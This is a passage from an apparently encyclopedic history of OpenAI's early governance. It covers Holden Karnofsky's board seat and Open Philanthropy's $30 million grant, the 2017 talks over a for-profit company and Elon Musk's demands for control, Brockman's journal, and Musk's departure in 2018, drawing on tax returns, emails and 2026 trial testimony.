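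Keeping them off the board also had a practical advantage, because the board had to set their pay. Sutskever received $1.9 million in 2016, including a $1 million bonus, and his total package came to about 14% of the charity's revenue. In February Brockman asked Musk and Altman for guidance on salaries, saying he didn't "feel comfortable making decisions here on my own". Musk told him to go higher. Even with a board seat, Brockman might have had to abstain from voting on this question.

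### What the first directors knew

The first board had a lot of experience starting companies, but none of its members was an AI researcher. In February 2016 Musk wrote to Sutskever, Brockman and Altman that he was surprised the field was taking so long to "figure out concepts", since it didn't "sound super hard". Sutskever replied that solving concepts would not by itself produce AI, and listed other unsolved problems, such as getting a system to apply what it learned in one task to another. The directors could get expert advice whenever they asked, but no one with a vote could judge the research independently of the people doing it.

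They had better access to legal advice. Besides Levy and Y Combinator's legal team, they used Adler & Colvin, a San Francisco firm that specialises in nonprofits. It represented OpenAI in the exemption application and filed its California registration. OpenAI spent $161,601 on legal fees in 2016. The bylaws protected directors who relied in good faith on such advisers.

Despite good advice, OpenAI was sometimes poorly administered. It registered late in California and reported that no independent accountant had audited its 2016 accounts, although its revenue of $13.8 million was well above the level at which its bylaws required an audit committee.

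Gates, Omidyar and Moskovitz, who were in the June plan but never joined, would have helped most here. Gates and Omidyar had each built a large philanthropic organisation, and Moskovitz was the main funder of Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that got a seat on the board in 2017.

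## Holden Karnofsky's seat and the $30 million grant, 2017

Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board in 2017, alongside a $30 million grant to OpenAI from Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), where he was executive director. He was the first outsider of the kind Altman had planned for in November 2015. Moskovitz, who funded Open Philanthropy, never joined the board himself.

OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with a bigger proposal. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) gives the terms. OpenAI would receive $10 million a year for three years. Karnofsky would join the board and, "jointly with one other Board member", oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. OpenAI could spend the money on any of its work, and Open Philanthropy got no equity.

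Before recommending the grant in March 2017, Open Philanthropy visited OpenAI's office, talked to its leaders and consulted other AI laboratories and safety groups.

### The second overseer

Open Philanthropy did not name the director who was to share oversight with Karnofsky, but there were few candidates. Musk, Altman and Clark were on the board that winter. Brockman and Sutskever joined, probably in 2017, though the exact dates are uncertain.

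The evidence is circumstantial, but Altman is the person most likely to have chosen Karnofsky for the board. He had proposed a "Safety Board" in 2015, with himself and Musk as its first members. He dealt with Karnofsky over money in September 2017, and in January 2018 he asked OpenAI's safety staff about a plan to raise funds by selling a cryptocurrency, then told Musk they had "a lot of concerns". Musk is also a possibility, but by August 2017 Brockman and Sutskever were wondering how many hours he could spare for OpenAI.

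The two overseers' powers are also unclear. The bylaws that OpenAI filed in California put every activity under the board's "ultimate direction", so two directors could not halt a project on their own unless the board had delegated that power to them. If the second overseer was Altman, Karnofsky shared the job with someone who would soon run the company.

### Paying for influence

Open Philanthropy said the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership". It thought the money would probably do some good by itself, but that was a secondary reason.

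Open Philanthropy's argument for the grant started from the view that leading AI laboratories would help determine whether safety research became a respectable career, and would influence policy if transformative AI seemed close. Transformative AI was its term for AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. It was looking for laboratories outside universities and government that were openly trying to build such AI, were advancing the state of the art and employed top researchers. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted best.

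Open Philanthropy then argued that if transformative AI arrived within twenty years, OpenAI was fairly likely to have far more influence over events than groups that only studied the risks. It found planning ten years ahead very hard, so it preferred a close relationship with a leading laboratory to a bet on any particular line of research. It was also willing to spend a lot on "a relatively small chance of very large impact". The grant is therefore difficult to judge by its results, since a bet of this kind can be reasonable and still fail.

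Open Philanthropy had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on spreading AI as widely as possible, because it thought some breakthroughs might need to stay secret. By 2017 OpenAI had said publicly that it expected to keep some technology private for safety reasons, and Open Philanthropy no longer knew of any clear disagreement.

Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week for all-hands and other meetings. The bylaws required the board to meet only once a year, so this was a much bigger commitment than the seat itself demanded. He expected to argue for:

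- alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, as far as there was promising work to do
- intensive analysis of the policy problems that AI might cause in future
- high-quality basic research

Open Philanthropy also hoped to connect OpenAI with groups worried about AI risk, such as Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, another of its grantees.

Open Philanthropy would review the partnership informally every year and more deeply after three years. Each year it would consider whether the partnership had changed anything concrete at OpenAI or in its own thinking, whether OpenAI was still a leading laboratory, and how far the two organisations agreed about risk. Renewal would depend on whether OpenAI seemed "a significant positive force" for reducing the risks, "and/or" whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was tangibly helping it become one. On that wording, meeting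 either test would be enough. The second was partly a test of Karnofsky's own usefulness, and he headed the organisation that would apply it.

### Karnofsky's background and household

Karnofsky worked at a hedge fund before co-founding GiveWell, which looks for charities that do the most good per dollar. Open Philanthropy grew out of a GiveWell project. He therefore knew more about running and judging nonprofits than the founding directors did, but like them he was not an AI researcher.

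Karnofsky relied on advisers for technical judgement. Open Philanthropy disclosed that two of its technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were OpenAI researchers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. It also said that its choice of OpenAI and DeepMind as the leading laboratories rested "in large part" on its technical advisers' views, so OpenAI employees were among those advising it on the $30 million grant.

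The ties had an advantage, since it is hard to hide things from a director who lives with two senior researchers. But Karnofsky was supposed to oversee safety work that his housemates were doing, and he could hardly judge it impartially. One of them, Christiano, led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021, according to the OpenAI Foundation, whose board he joined in 2026.

Daniela Amodei joined OpenAI from the payments company Stripe in 2018, after the grant was made. Once she and Karnofsky had married, her salary mattered to whether he counted as an independent director, because the tax return's definition excludes anyone whose close relative earns more than $10,000 a year from the charity. From 2019 employees could also receive a stake in OpenAI LP, so her job may have given the household a financial interest in the company even if Karnofsky had none of his own.

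The nonprofit paid Dario Amodei, Karnofsky's brother-in-law, $384,167 in 2018, which raised a similar problem. OpenAI's *Supplemental Information to Form 990 or 990-EZ*, attached to that year's return, states that a committee of "disinterested" directors set the pay of officers and key employees. That should have kept Karnofsky out of decisions about Amodei's pay, if OpenAI counted their family relationship as an interest.

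### How much $30 million was to OpenAI

The grant was 3% of the $1 billion announced in 2015, but a much larger share of the money that actually arrived. The table is based on the revenue in ProPublica's data and the assumption that Open Philanthropy paid $10 million in each of 2017 and 2018, as planned.

| Year | Revenue on the tax return | $10 million as a share | Revenue with the $20 million pledge counted in 2017 | $10 million as a share |
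|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $13.8 million | No grant yet | $13.8 million | No grant yet |
| 2017 | $33.2 million | 30% | $53.2 million | 19% |
| 2018 | $50.0 million | 20% | $30.0 million | 33% |

The last two columns are there because of a $20 million pledge, which a donor made to OpenAI in 2017 and paid in 2018. OpenAI counted the money as 2018 revenue on its tax return but as 2017 revenue in its financial statements. The growth in revenue from 2017 to 2018 on the tax returns therefore comes entirely from the timing of that payment.

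OpenAI didn't name the donor of the $20 million pledge. Open Philanthropy still owed that amount after its first $10 million, so the pledge could be the rest of its grant, paid early. But the published schedule spread the remaining money over two years, and another donor could easily have promised a round $20 million. If the donor was Open Philanthropy, it supplied 36% of OpenAI's revenue in 2017 and 2018 combined.

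The uncertainty matters less over the longer run. The full $30 million was between a fifth and a quarter of all donations to the nonprofit from 2016 to 2020, and about four-fifths as much as the $38 million Musk gave.

OpenAI took in $4.6 million more than it spent in 2017. Without the grant's first instalment of $10 million, and with the same spending, it would have run a deficit of $5.4 million and ended the year with more liabilities than assets.

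Open Philanthropy had said it was often reluctant to provide too much of any organisation's funding, because the organisation might come to answer mainly to its funder. The funder would then have to choose between giving advice that might be distorting and leaving the organisation "with essentially no accountability". Open Philanthropy was comfortable with the OpenAI grant because OpenAI had other significant sources of money. Musk was one of the largest, but he stopped his regular payments within months.

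### When the seat began, and why it outlasted the grant

March 2017 is the best estimate for the start of Karnofsky's term, though the announcement that month said only that he "will join" the board. The form OpenAI filed with California in August leaves him out, but its list of directors was probably months old by then. The federal returns list him as an unpaid director for every year from 2017 to 2021 but not for 2016, which is consistent with a start in March or later in 2017.

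The bylaws reserved no board seat for donors, so the existing directors had to elect Karnofsky, although people often say that Open Philanthropy bought the seat. He held it personally, because members could not transfer a membership "for value or otherwise". If he changed jobs, he could not hand the seat to a colleague at Open Philanthropy, but he could vote to elect one. He had a vote, notice of meetings and a member's legal right to inspect the charity's books, none of which a donor would have had.

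Karnofsky's term did not depend on Open Philanthropy's payments, which explains why he stayed on the board after they ended. The three annual payments should have ended in 2019. Donors gave only $2.7 million in 2020 and $3,066 in 2021 to the nonprofit, so Open Philanthropy clearly did not renew its grant to the nonprofit at $10 million a year. Karnofsky left in 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest because his wife had helped to start Anthropic, a rival AI company.

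A renewal might have been awkward anyway, because Karnofsky would have been an officer of the organisation giving the money and a director of the one receiving it. The bylaws' rule on interested directors would therefore have applied to the agreement.

### What he did with the seat

The clearest glimpse of Karnofsky as a director comes from an email of 22 September 2017, when the founders' talks about turning OpenAI into a for-profit company were collapsing. Shivon Zilis, then a liaison between Musk and OpenAI, wrote to Musk about a conversation with Altman. According to her email, reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Altman had mentioned that "Holden was irked by the move to for-profit" and that Karnofsky had potentially offered a larger sum if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit, but hadn't firmly committed. Altman "threw out a $100M figure".

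Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* identifies "Holden" as Karnofsky, almost certainly correctly. It is less certain what he offered, because the email is Zilis's summary of Altman's summary, and the $100 million may have been Altman's guess. Altman was also telling Musk that he still supported the nonprofit structure, which gave him a reason to make its prospects sound good.

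If the offer was real, it could have mattered a great deal. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* describes Brockman and Sutskever as preferring a company but open to staying in a standalone nonprofit "if it could raise enough funding". A gift of $100 million would have been three-quarters of what the charity raised in its first five years. But a month earlier the two men had discussed raising between $200 million and $1 billion at the outset, so even this might not have satisfied them. The tax returns list no gift on that scale.

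The episode does not fit well with the argument for the grant, which Open Philanthropy had expected to bring it influence through Karnofsky's presence and advice. When OpenAI's structure was in question, Altman passed on to Musk the possibility of more money. Karnofsky neither sent nor received the published emails in which Musk, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever argued about control. He had a vote on the nonprofit's board, but the people deciding its future seem to have been negotiating without him. In January 2018, Musk called the board situation "very weak", though he did not mention Karnofsky.

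Some later developments match what Karnofsky said he would argue for. In April 2018 OpenAI was about to publish a charter that committed it to do research on making AGI safe, and to stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious rival that came close to building AGI first. By March 2019, safety and policy were two of OpenAI's three main areas of work.

The timing is the only evidence that Karnofsky was responsible for all this. Amodei and Christiano also wanted safety research, and they were at OpenAI every day. The charter warned that OpenAI would probably publish less in future, but OpenAI had already said it expected this before he joined the board.

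### The dispute over the price

The first published criticisms appeared within weeks. Some people thought $30 million was a bargain for a seat on the board of a billion-dollar organisation. The blogger Ben Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that the low price was the problem. If the money meant little to OpenAI, he reasoned, OpenAI must have wanted something else, most obviously Open Philanthropy's support. "The important thing is mutual validation," he wrote. He argued that donors who relied on Open Philanthropy's judgement would later take the grant as proof that OpenAI was a good place to send money for AI safety. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants put together.

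Several readers objected. One, writing as Aceso Under Glass, saw no evidence that OpenAI needed legitimacy, since it already had famous founders and all the talent it wanted. She suggested that OpenAI might have been happy to give Karnofsky a seat for free, and that charging for it made other organisations easier to turn away. Another reader pointed out that OpenAI's billion dollars was in pledges rather than in the bank, so $30 million might be a significant part of what it could spend.

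Tax returns later showed that the second reader was right, which undermines Hoffman's inference that OpenAI must have wanted something other than money. But Hoffman had anticipated this objection. He argued that if the grant was large enough to expand OpenAI substantially, then Open Philanthropy was helping to scale up an organisation he believed was making AI more dangerous.

That became the main criticism of the grant after OpenAI's success. It came up repeatedly on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Open Philanthropy was the movement's largest funder, and Tasha McCauley, who served on the board with Karnofsky, also has ties to the movement, according to Gizmodo's *The Old OpenAI Board*.

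Moskovitz also replied there, after rereading messages from 2016 and debriefing Karnofsky. He thought there was "effectively 0%" chance that OpenAI would have failed to start without the grant. He was surely right, because OpenAI had been running for more than a year, but most of the critics were making a different point, that without the grant OpenAI would have had less money, or worse terms, and would have moved more slowly.

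Moskovitz thought that without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have run short of money earlier and so created its profit-making company sooner. He hoped the grant had slowed things down. He also wrote that, without it, the original donors might instead have given more.

The first of these is plausible, because OpenAI's reserves at the end of 2017 were smaller than Open Philanthropy's annual payment, and its leaders were already trying to design a company that summer. The second is much less plausible, because the original donors gave only a small part of what OpenAI had announced, and Musk was cutting back.

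A critic on the forum compared AI research to drawing balls from an urn, using invented figures of $1 million per draw and a 1% chance of a breakthrough each time. Other donors gave the nonprofit about $103 million by the end of 2020, which on this model would buy a 64% chance of at least one breakthrough. Adding Open Philanthropy's $30 million would raise the chance to 74%, so the grant matters, though less than if OpenAI had had no other money. Moskovitz disliked the analogy. Having sat on the board of Vicarious, another AI laboratory, he thought investors would back a good team for reaching smaller milestones, without waiting for a breakthrough.

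Moskovitz also disputed that OpenAI had given up much by offering the seat. New organisations normally offer board seats to major funders, and he remembered Altman's attitude as "hey would you like to join in on this?" with no hard feelings if the answer was no. Moskovitz's money paid for the grant, so he is not a neutral source, but his account fits with Altman having wanted Moskovitz himself in 2015.

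A defender of the grant conceded a point closer to Hoffman's original complaint. He thought the $30 million mattered less than Open Philanthropy's implicit endorsement, which had encouraged effective altruists to take jobs at OpenAI. He guessed that such people had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years, though he didn't think most of them were there because of the grant. He still judged it good overall because of the safety work they did and the influence they gained.

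It is hard to establish what Karnofsky achieved in return. Moskovitz wrote that Karnofsky had been "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them, but Moskovitz wasn't sure what else he could share for legal reasons. Another forum user recalled Ajeya Cotra, an Open Philanthropy researcher, saying that the seat had led to improvements, which a confidentiality agreement prevented her from describing. Neither account includes an example that an outsider could check, though the first question Open Philanthropy had set for its own review was whether the partnership produced "concrete differences".

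In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Karnofsky accepted that faster progress in AI leaves less time to prepare, which he considered bad, but he didn't accept that OpenAI had been a negative force. He thought it had set some important precedents and probably cared more about the risks than whatever company would have existed in its place. He also defended the grant separately from OpenAI's overall record, because much of the grant's purpose had been to take part in early decisions.

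## The dispute over control and Elon Musk's departure, 2017 to 2018

Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, the two who ran OpenAI's laboratory, were the next to join the board. In the summer of 2017 they began negotiating with Musk and Altman over a for-profit company. The four could not agree on who would control it, and Musk left the nonprofit's board in February 2018.

### How Brockman and Sutskever got their seats

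The tax data in ProPublica show that Brockman was a director for at least part of 2017, but not which month he joined. They list only Sutskever's research job, so they don't show when he joined the board. The earliest firm evidence that he was a director is from 20 February 2018, when OpenAI (2018) announced that the board was "now" Brockman, Sutskever, Karnofsky and Altman. Sutskever probably joined in 2017 too, because OpenAI's account says he and Brockman considered removing Musk from the board in November 2017, which would have been less realistic without votes of their own.

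Under the bylaws, the directors in office elected them. At the start of 2017 the directors were Musk, Altman and Clark (and possibly Levy), and Karnofsky could vote once he had joined. The tax returns don't show who proposed the two men or how anyone voted. Altman had planned a seat for Sutskever in November 2015, so he was presumably in favour. Musk was on good terms with both men until the late summer. In June Sutskever began sending him a research update every two weeks, and Musk called the first one "great". The election was therefore probably uncontested.

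Sutskever was the first AI researcher on the board. Fortune (2023) describes him as a leading expert in deep learning, the kind of machine learning behind most modern AI. He had worked on machine translation at Google and, as a graduate student, on AlexNet, an image-recognition system that helped start the deep-learning boom. Brockman knew the staff, the engineering and the budget.

Both knew much less about governance. In an email to Musk and Altman that September, they wrote that they understood "technical execution" but did not know how decisions about structure would play out, even over the next month.

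Clark left the board at some point in 2017 but kept his job. The return for that year lists him as a director, chief operating officer and treasurer. The 2018 return gives only his staff titles, so if OpenAI filled it in correctly, he had left the board by 31 December 2017. He may have given up his seat because his bosses now had seats of their own, but that is a guess.

| Date | Directors, leaving out Levy | OpenAI employees |
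|---|---|---|
| Start of 2017 | Musk, Altman, Clark | 1 of 3 |
| End of 2017 | Musk, Altman, Karnofsky, Brockman, probably Sutskever | 2 of 5 |
| After Musk left | Altman, Karnofsky, Brockman, Sutskever | 2 of 4 |

At the start of the year, Musk and Altman could outvote the rest of the board, but by the end they needed a third vote. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever could form a majority without Musk or Karnofsky. If Altman sided with Musk against Brockman and Sutskever, Karnofsky would have the deciding vote.

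### The case for a company

The founders wanted a company because computing was expensive. In June 2017 Sutskever told Musk that the smallest computing cluster a laboratory needed to compete had become 10 to 100 times larger. In July he wrote that OpenAI needed to go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible, and from 55 staff to 200 by January 2020. He thought the hardware for AGI might cost less than $10 billion in all. OpenAI's total revenue for 2017 was $33.2 million.

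Musk was open to a change of structure before the talks began. According to Brockman's notes of a meeting on 13 July, which OpenAI published in 2024, Musk thought the nonprofit structure had been right early on but "may not be the right one now". Eight days later Musk sent Brockman and Sutskever an article about China's plans for AI and suggested it might be another reason to "change course". Brockman agreed and proposed a for-profit company for research and hardware from 2018, followed eventually by a government project.

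On 11 August, OpenAI's software beat a top professional at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2. Musk wrote that night that this was "the triggering event" for OpenAI's next step. Over the following six weeks, the four founders negotiated over shares, board seats and the job of chief executive.

### The meeting in late August

The account of the best-known episode of the talks comes from Brockman's testimony in May 2026. AIChief's *How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman*, a repost of a TechCrunch report, has the most detail. Musk had recently given each of his co-founders a Tesla Model 3, which Brockman took as an attempt to win them over while Musk and Altman were competing for their support. Sutskever had commissioned a painting of a Tesla to give Musk in return.

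At the meeting, the others told Musk that they would not give him control of the company. Brockman testified that Musk sat thinking for several minutes and then said, "I decline." He got up and stormed around the table, and Brockman thought Musk was going to hit him. Musk took the painting, headed for the door, then turned and asked when they would be leaving OpenAI.

Piedmont Exedra, which carried the Local News Matters report from the courtroom, also reports Brockman's testimony that Musk stormed around the table and that Brockman feared Musk would hit him. Because both reporters heard the same witness, their accounts can confirm only what he said in court. Brockman was a defendant with a stake in OpenAI worth almost $30 billion, and Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, mocked the story as a complaint that Musk had been "mean".

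Emails from the following weeks also suggest that the meeting was less final than Brockman described. About a fortnight later, Musk wrote to Sutskever and Brockman that he was impressed by their discussions of shares and board seats and had "a really good feeling about this". Musk may well have lost his temper in August, but the talks continued until 20 September.

### Shares and seats in the new company

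Zilis, who carried messages between Musk and OpenAI, counted more than 20 versions of the plan, so each surviving figure reflects only one point in the negotiation.

Musk's co-founders suggested equal shares, perhaps with more for anyone who put in cash. On 4 September Zilis texted Brockman that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about getting between 50% and 60%, which would have left the rest for the other three founders, the staff and other investors. According to OpenAI, Musk said he needed $80 billion for a city on Mars. Brockman gave similar testimony about Mars.

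Musk also wanted to be chief executive, at least at first. Altman seems to have wanted the title too, since Brockman and Sutskever told him in the September email that they didn't understand why it mattered so much to him.

Under the plan for the company's board in the texts of 4 September, Musk would always have three seats or a quarter of the seats, whichever was more. On the night of 12 September, he asked for four seats. These would belong to the first round of investors, and he would hold a "supermajority" in that round. Sutskever, Brockman and Altman would have three seats, elected by the ordinary shareholders.

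Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". The board would grow to 12 people, or more likely 16, with seats for new lead investors and independent directors. He wanted every member to understand technology deeply, know at least the basics of AI, and have good morals.

| Size of the company's board | Musk's seats, 4 September | Share | Musk's seats, 12 September | Share |
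|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 43% | 4 | 57% |
| 12 | 3 | 25% | 4 | 33% |
| 16 | 4 | 25% | 4 | 25% |

The two proposals would have had the same effect on a board of 16. The extra seat mattered at the start because it would have turned a minority of the first seven seats into a majority.

Musk and OpenAI agree on these numbers but not on how long his control would have lasted. Ortutay (2026), in *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings*, reports Musk's testimony that he sought a majority stake and four of the seven board seats at first, but that new shareholders would have diluted his control. He compared this with Tesla, where he once had a majority and now has about 15%. OpenAI says he never gave any assurance that he would give up his board majority.

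Musk's email partly supports both sides. A single new director would have ended his majority, leaving him with four seats out of eight. But its terms required all but one of the existing directors to approve each new one, so any two could block an appointment. Musk may have sincerely intended to give up control quickly, but he and one of his appointees could have kept the board at seven, and so preserved his majority, for as long as they liked.

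### What would have happened to the nonprofit's board

All these seats were on the board of a new company, not the nonprofit's board. In his email, Musk gave the nonprofit no seats on the company's board. On a call that September, he said he wouldn't shut the nonprofit down and that it should "still exist in some form", according to notes that OpenAI published in 2026. If the staff and research had moved to the company on those terms, the nonprofit's directors would have had very little left to govern.

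They would still have had to approve the move. All four negotiators expected shares in the company, so the bylaws' rule on interested directors would have applied to any contract between it and the charity. If Sutskever already had his seat, the only directors without a stake would have been Karnofsky and, if he was still on the board, Clark. To use the bylaws' first route, the founders would have needed approval from Karnofsky, who, by Altman's account, disliked the idea. Otherwise they would have had to show that the deal was fair to the charity.

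On 15 September Musk had his wealth manager, Jared Birchall, incorporate Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc. as a public benefit corporation, a business with a stated public purpose as well as shareholders. The founders called this a "B-corp" in their messages.

In her January 2026 order, published by FindLaw, Judge Gonzalez Rogers described Musk's position differently, writing that he "insisted" throughout that OpenAI remain a "philanthropic endeavor". The phrase comes from the September call, but OpenAI's fuller notes show Musk asking how to turn the nonprofit into something "essentially" philanthropic that was also a B-corp or an ordinary company. The judge had to read the evidence in the way most favourable to Musk at that stage of the case, so her summary is a poor guide to what he wanted in September 2017, and the emails and texts are better evidence.

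### "Honest Thoughts"

By 19 September Brockman and Sutskever were close to accepting Musk's terms. The next day, Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts", which he and Brockman had both signed. They wrote that they had kept quiet about their worries because they were afraid of losing Musk and Altman as partners.

They told Musk that they were willing to give up their shares and personal control, and to make themselves "easily firable", in order to work with him. But they objected that his terms gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he didn't want such control, but the negotiation had convinced them that he did. For example, he insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, even though he claimed to hate the job. OpenAI existed partly because Musk feared that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind,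 might create an "AGI dictatorship". They thought it a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk could do the same.

They credited Altman with acting as a counterweight to Musk on the nonprofit, and with standing his ground on control when they had not. But they wrote that they hadn't been able to fully trust his judgement, because his reasons for wanting to be chief executive kept changing. They asked whether AGI was really his main motive and how it related to his "political goals".

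They also criticized themselves, writing that they hadn't pushed back on control because they were influenced by the prospect of making money within two or three years. This admission makes the email more credible as a record of what they thought, since it would have been odd to include in a document meant to make them look good.

Musk replied nine minutes later. He told them to leave and start something themselves or "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit", and he would stop funding it until they made a firm commitment to stay. Otherwise he would be "a fool" paying for them to create a start-up. He added that this was not an ultimatum to accept his earlier terms, which were "no longer on the table". Altman answered that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit. (The judge dates his reply to the next day. OpenAI's copy has it in the same minute as Musk's email, which is probably a copying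 error.)

Altman also told the jury that when the founders discussed what would happen to Musk's control, Musk suggested that he might "pass it to my children", according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. OpenAI had made the same claim in January. The September email doesn't mention the alleged remark, although it would have been a powerful example of the danger the email's writers described. Molo also challenged Altman's honesty. When he asked whether Altman always told the truth, Altman replied that there had surely been times when he did not, as OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) reports.

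### Musk asks for two more seats on the nonprofit's board

After the talks on the company failed, Musk turned to the nonprofit's board. According to OpenAI, Zilis told Brockman and Sutskever in early October that Musk wanted them to "commit" to the nonprofit. Musk would get two more board seats and might start giving money again. Brockman and Sutskever would promise to stay for a time, which Brockman testified was two years, and not to recruit OpenAI's staff if they later left.

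Assuming Clark had left and Sutskever had joined, two more seats would have brought the board from five to seven, the most the bylaws allowed. Musk and his two appointees would have had three of the seven votes. They could not have run OpenAI by themselves, but the other four directors would all have had to agree to remove Musk.

The board would have had to elect Musk's candidates or change the bylaws. Neither happened, because Brockman and Sutskever never accepted his conditions. They doubted that a nonprofit could raise enough money and worried that Musk would start a competitor anyway.

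### Brockman's journal and the idea of removing Musk

Musk's lawyers obtained Brockman's private journal during the lawsuit. The part covering the six weeks of talks runs to about a hundred typed pages. Brockman described it in court as a "stream of thought" in which he sometimes contradicted himself.

The notes most important to the board's history are from 6 November 2017. They record a conversation in which Altman said he would like Musk "to stay on board, not go to war", but that he did not feel strongly about it and cared more about keeping Brockman and Sutskever happy. After breakfast with Sutskever, Brockman wrote that "we truly want the b-corp", and later, of Musk, that "the true answer is that we want him out".

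If Sutskever was a director by then, he, Altman and Brockman had enough votes to remove Musk from the five-member board. Altman seems to have been willing to do whatever the other two wanted, but Sutskever felt that they "morally should not be kicking elon out" and should try to make the nonprofit work. OpenAI says this is why they never put the matter to a vote.

In the same entry, Brockman also described a meeting with Musk, who complained that he hadn't expected to provide 70% of the cash and that other famous supporters had given nothing. "Dustin", presumably Moskovitz, had donated but didn't show up in person. Musk's percentage was probably a little high. Excluding rent, he had given about $25 million, roughly 60% of what OpenAI had received by the end of 2017, if Altman's forgiven loan is left out. Musk doubted that anyone would give the $10 billion they wanted but encouraged them to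 try. He was happy for other donors to have "any fancy title" and for his own to be reduced.

Musk's lawyers used the journal to argue that his co-founders had deceived him. They relied on three passages in particular:

- Brockman wrote that they "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because if they became a B-corp three months later, "then it was a lie".
- He predicted that turning OpenAI into a for-profit would mean "a very nasty fight", and that Musk's story would "correctly" be that they hadn't been honest with him.
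- He wrote that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from him", and "pretty morally bankrupt" to convert it to a B-corp without him.

OpenAI answers that Brockman was deciding whether to accept Musk's conditions from October. On this reading, the first passage shows him refusing to make a promise he might break. This is convincing, because if Brockman had been planning to deceive Musk, he would have had no reason to worry about the wording.

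The second passage is more damaging. In September, Brockman had told Musk through Zilis that he would like to continue with the nonprofit structure, and after the November meeting he noted that they had told Musk they wanted to raise money through the nonprofit. Musk could reasonably have concluded that they had given up on a company. OpenAI replies that their preference for a company was no secret and that they had discussed it with Musk's staff. It also points out that Brockman, in the same notes, ranked a B-corp first, a well-funded nonprofit second and quitting third.

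Brockman testified that the line about stealing referred to throwing Musk off the board. This explains the word "steal", but the journal's next sentence is about converting to a company without Musk, so Brockman evidently had both steps in mind. Brockman had called the plan wrong, and he and the others did not remove Musk. They created a company after he left, though OpenAI says it offered him shares, which he declined.

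Molo emphasized an earlier line, from September, in which Brockman asked himself what would "take me to $1B". According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026), Molo pressed Brockman on why he hadn't donated most of his stake to the nonprofit. Brockman pointed to the wealth the nonprofit had gained since Musk left and said he had been reflecting on whether he would be satisfied with his work. But in the same entry he listed two things that Musk's terms would ruin, "our ability to choose" and "the economics". Money was clearly one of his reasons for resisting Musk, as he and Sutskever had more or less admitted in the September email. The jury didn't have to decide what Brockman's motives were, because it found that Musk had sued too late.

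### Why Musk left

Over the winter, Musk argued that OpenAI should join Tesla, which could pay for it as a "cash cow". His co-founders refused. According to OpenAI, he briefly supported their plan to raise $10 billion by selling a cryptocurrency, then changed his mind.

On 31 January 2018 Musk wrote to Brockman, Sutskever and Altman that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". He could see only two ways forward, a major expansion of OpenAI or of Tesla's AI work, and perhaps both at once. Expanding OpenAI would take far more donations and "highly credible people joining our board". If nothing changed, he would cut his involvement to "near zero" and say so publicly. Brockman replied that evening with six suggestions for new directors, whose names OpenAI removed before publishing the email. He also wrote that OpenAI should try its "best to remain a non-profit".

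OpenAI announced Musk's departure three weeks later, in a post that began by welcoming new donors. OpenAI explained that Tesla was becoming more focused on AI and that leaving would "eliminate a potential future conflict" for Musk. This was true but incomplete, because the conflict already existed. In early 2017, while he was a director of the charity, Musk had asked OpenAI to send a team to help with Tesla's self-driving software. Brockman, Sutskever and two colleagues spent considerable time on it, and Musk then hired one of those colleagues, Andrej Karpathy, to work at Tesla.

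Few employees believed the official reason for Musk's departure, according to Semafor's *The secret history of Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and OpenAI*, which drew on eight people familiar with the events. In their account, Musk told Altman in early 2018 that OpenAI had fallen fatally behind Google and offered to take control and run it himself. Altman, Brockman and others refused, and Musk left.

The emails broadly support this but suggest a different order of events. Musk demanded to run a new company in September 2017. In the published emails from January 2018, he doesn't ask to run OpenAI, but he was pushing the merger with Tesla, which he already ran. Semafor's sources may have combined the two proposals, or they may have regarded the merger as another bid for control. OpenAI did regard it that way, and wrote in its 2025 counterclaims that Musk quit because his co-founders refused to give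 him either control or a merger.

Musk gave a different account at the trial. He testified that he began to lose confidence in Altman and Brockman during the 2017 negotiations and came to doubt that Altman would keep OpenAI a nonprofit. By late 2022 he believed that Altman was trying to "steal the charity".

Musk's email of 20 September 2017 fits this account quite well, since he objected to funding what might become someone else's start-up. His email of January 2018 fits it less well. In it he complained about Google, the shortage of money, the weak board and his co-founders' management. He did oppose the cryptocurrency sale, but his reason was that OpenAI would lose its credibility.

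Musk and OpenAI agree that he thought it was losing to Google. OpenAI says that at a farewell meeting with staff on 20 February, he told them to pursue the billions they needed however they could and said he would work on advanced AI at Tesla. In December he wrote to Brockman and Sutskever that without dramatic changes OpenAI's chance of being relevant was "0%. Not 1%."

Musk most likely left because he thought OpenAI would fail on its current path and his co-founders wouldn't let him change it. The Tesla conflict was real, but he had tolerated it for at least a year.

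### Whether he resigned

Musk resigned. The 2018 tax return, which Clark signed in November 2019, records his resignation (Siviq, *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*), as does OpenAI's motion for summary judgment (2025). Gonzalez Rogers listed the resignation among the undisputed facts.

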